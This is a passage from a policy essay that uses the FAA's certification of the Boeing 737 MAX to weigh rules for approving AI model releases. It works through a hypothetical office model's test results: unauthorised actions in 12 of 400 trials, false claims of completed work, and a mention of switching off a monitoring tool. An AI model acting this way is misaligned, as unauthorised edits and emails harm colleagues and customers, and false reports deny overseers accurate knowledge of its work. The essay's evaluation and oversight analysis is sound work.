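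The FAA therefore had the power to refuse the certificate but lacked an important test result. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An outside body with a veto over AI models would need the right to see every failed run, including those from the developer's own tests.

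In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the OIG also found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough. Giving a public agency the final decision does not ensure that its managers will listen to its experts.

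The OIG also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to existing aircraft. The 737 MAX was the latest version of a design the FAA first certified in 1967. AI developers often release new versions of older models too, so an approval rule would have to specify which changes require a new assessment.

Congress has since made it unlawful to interfere with the work of employees who certify aircraft for the FAA, including by putting undue pressure on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. In 2024, an expert panel made 53 more recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, and the FAA accepted them all, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*.

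The FAA kept delegation after the crashes, but it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, which confirm that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. From September 2025, the agency and Boeing issued some of these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that its findings on production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it returned the task to Boeing in July 2026. Airways, a trade publication, points out that Boeing is not certifying the aircraft's design again.

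An AI regulator could run a similar comparison by checking some routine model updates itself and leaving others to the developer. But it would learn little about whether the developer could be trusted to judge a new and unusual danger. That judgment is as different from a routine check as deciding whether MCAS is safe is from checking that an aircraft matches an approved design.

These cases do not show that an outside veto would make AI safer. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems, including those for aircraft and medical software, and found that public bodies tended to be more involved in industries with greater risks, but they did not measure how well the systems worked. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, which might require hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

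### Three rules applied to the ten behaviours

The office model failed on unauthorised actions, which it took in 12 of 400 trials (3%) against a limit of 1%. The result on false claims about completed work was inconclusive, with three such claims, and the model passed on the other eight behaviours. The outcome depends on which rule applies. In the table, the outside body requires the developer to show the model is safe.

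| Rule | Unauthorised actions (failed) | False claims (inconclusive) | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release but explain | The developer publishes the result and its reasons | It publishes the result | The model launches on time for everyone |
| Concession | A named executive or the board must sign | No signature, unless the rule also covers inconclusive results | The model may launch for some customers |
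| Outside veto | The body refuses until the developer shows a pass | The body refuses until a larger test shows a pass | The launch waits for repairs and more tests |

If a failed score only requires the developer to explain why it is releasing the model anyway, an office that gives the model 2,000 tasks a month can expect about 60 unauthorised actions and 15 false claims at the measured rates. The developer might argue that most of the unauthorised actions would be harmless edits. Customers who disagree could buy another model, but a colleague whose file the model changed would have had no say.

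Under the concession rule, an executive might allow release only to customers without shared folders, because 11 of the 12 failures came from the shared-folder scenario. The other scenarios produced one failure in 380 trials, but the 95% interval for that failure rate extends to about 1.5%, so the results would still not show whether the restricted product meets the 1% limit. The executive should either accept that doubt explicitly or order more tests.

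The outside body could withhold the model over the false claims alone. A conclusive result would take about 6,100 trials at the measured rate, which would mean more than 800 hours of grading by hand. A body that blocked only proven failures would not delay the release for this behaviour. The rule for inconclusive results can therefore matter as much as who makes the decision.

### Whether severity should decide what blocks a release

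The record uses the same 1% limit for every behaviour, although switching off a monitoring tool is much more serious than wrongly claiming to have formatted a document. If any failure could stop a release, developers would contest trivial failures as hard as dangerous ones. Testing many behaviours would also raise the chance of blocking a model by chance alone.

A better rule would block the release for behaviours that could cause irreversible harm, hurt people who did not choose to use the model, or escape the user's notice. The developer would have to fix other failures by a set date, but could keep selling the model in the meantime. Minor faults would still need a threshold, because small harms can add up when repeated millions of times.

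A developer has a reason to classify its failures as minor. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny. In 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. The FAA officials who then let Boeing remove it from the pilots' manual did not know about the change.

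A model's behaviour can also become more dangerous when the developer gives it new tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes this point about systems assessed under restricted access. Before testing, an evaluator should therefore classify each behaviour by the worst harm it could plausibly cause with the tools the released model will have. Someone outside the developer should approve the list of behaviours that block a release, and the list should be reconsidered whenever the developer adds a tool.

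The office model can edit files and send emails, so an unauthorised action could destroy a contract or send confidential data to a stranger. Even if all 12 observed failures were mild, unauthorised actions should block the release until the developer has restricted the tools or the model has passed a test with new scenarios. If the score for false claims of completed work is inconclusive, the developer could release the office model with a warning while running a larger test, because an office worker can often check whether the model has done what it claims. In a hospital, the same score should hold back the release, because a nurse might rely on the model's false claim to have recorded a patient's allergy.
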